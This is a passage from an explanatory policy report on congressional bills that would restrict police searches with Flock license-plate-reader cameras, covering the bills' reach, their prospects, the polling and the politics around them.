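Hawley's bill is the only one in the table that would stop this search everywhere, though it seems the mildest as written. The Burchett and Massie bills would let a town that pays for its own plate readers go on searching as it does now, though they sound much tougher. It is unclear how many towns pay for their own. Senators Britt and Warnock asked the Justice Department in September how much federal money had gone toward plate readers, and the answer would show how much those two bills could achieve.

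### Prospects

As of 6 December 2026, there was no public sign that either chamber had voted on any of these bills. It is unclear whether Hawley has formally filed his. CBS News' *Sen. Josh Hawley introduces bill aimed at stopping abuse of Flock cameras* and Smalley both treat it as introduced on 30 September, but on 4 October *U.S. Senator Josh Hawley to introduce Stop Flock Abuse Act* (Hardin, 2026) still described him as planning to introduce it.

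Smalley wrote in October that it was unclear whether leaders would make time for plate readers in the session after the November elections. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smalley also reported that observers thought such legislation had a real chance of succeeding and expected the issue to return in 2027.

The coalition is broad. Steube told The Atlanta Focal that Flock was "one of the very few things that Bernie Sanders and I agree upon." But members could still vote down each other's bills because they disagree about the remedy. Steube would let police keep the cameras and get warrants, while Sanders would strip federal funding from towns that have them.

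The August poll by Data for Progress doesn't show which remedy voters want. The 41% of respondents who view Flock cameras unfavorably could include both people who would be satisfied with a 10-day limit and people who want every camera removed. They are also less than a majority, so a member of Congress who supports the cameras would not obviously be defying the public.

Flock's stated policies on retention, data sales and facial recognition already come close to the terms of Hawley's bill, so the company has reason to prefer a national law like it. A ban on federal funding, or a rule that shrank the shared network, would threaten its business much more.

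Police are less united than they once were. Smalley reports that some officers and prosecutors have questioned whether Flock searches are constitutional, and Sheriff Teeple gave up his cameras for that reason. Other police will fight a warrant requirement, as the Durango chief did in Colorado, and will find sympathy in both parties.

Democrats will control both chambers in January, which should help Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders get a hearing. But the party won't have the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump could veto whatever passes. His attorney general has already dismissed the privacy concerns. Hawley's limits on retention, sales and facial recognition have the best chance of passing, because they would let police departments keep their cameras. A sponsor could also attach them to a large spending or transportation bill that Trump would be reluctant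 to veto.
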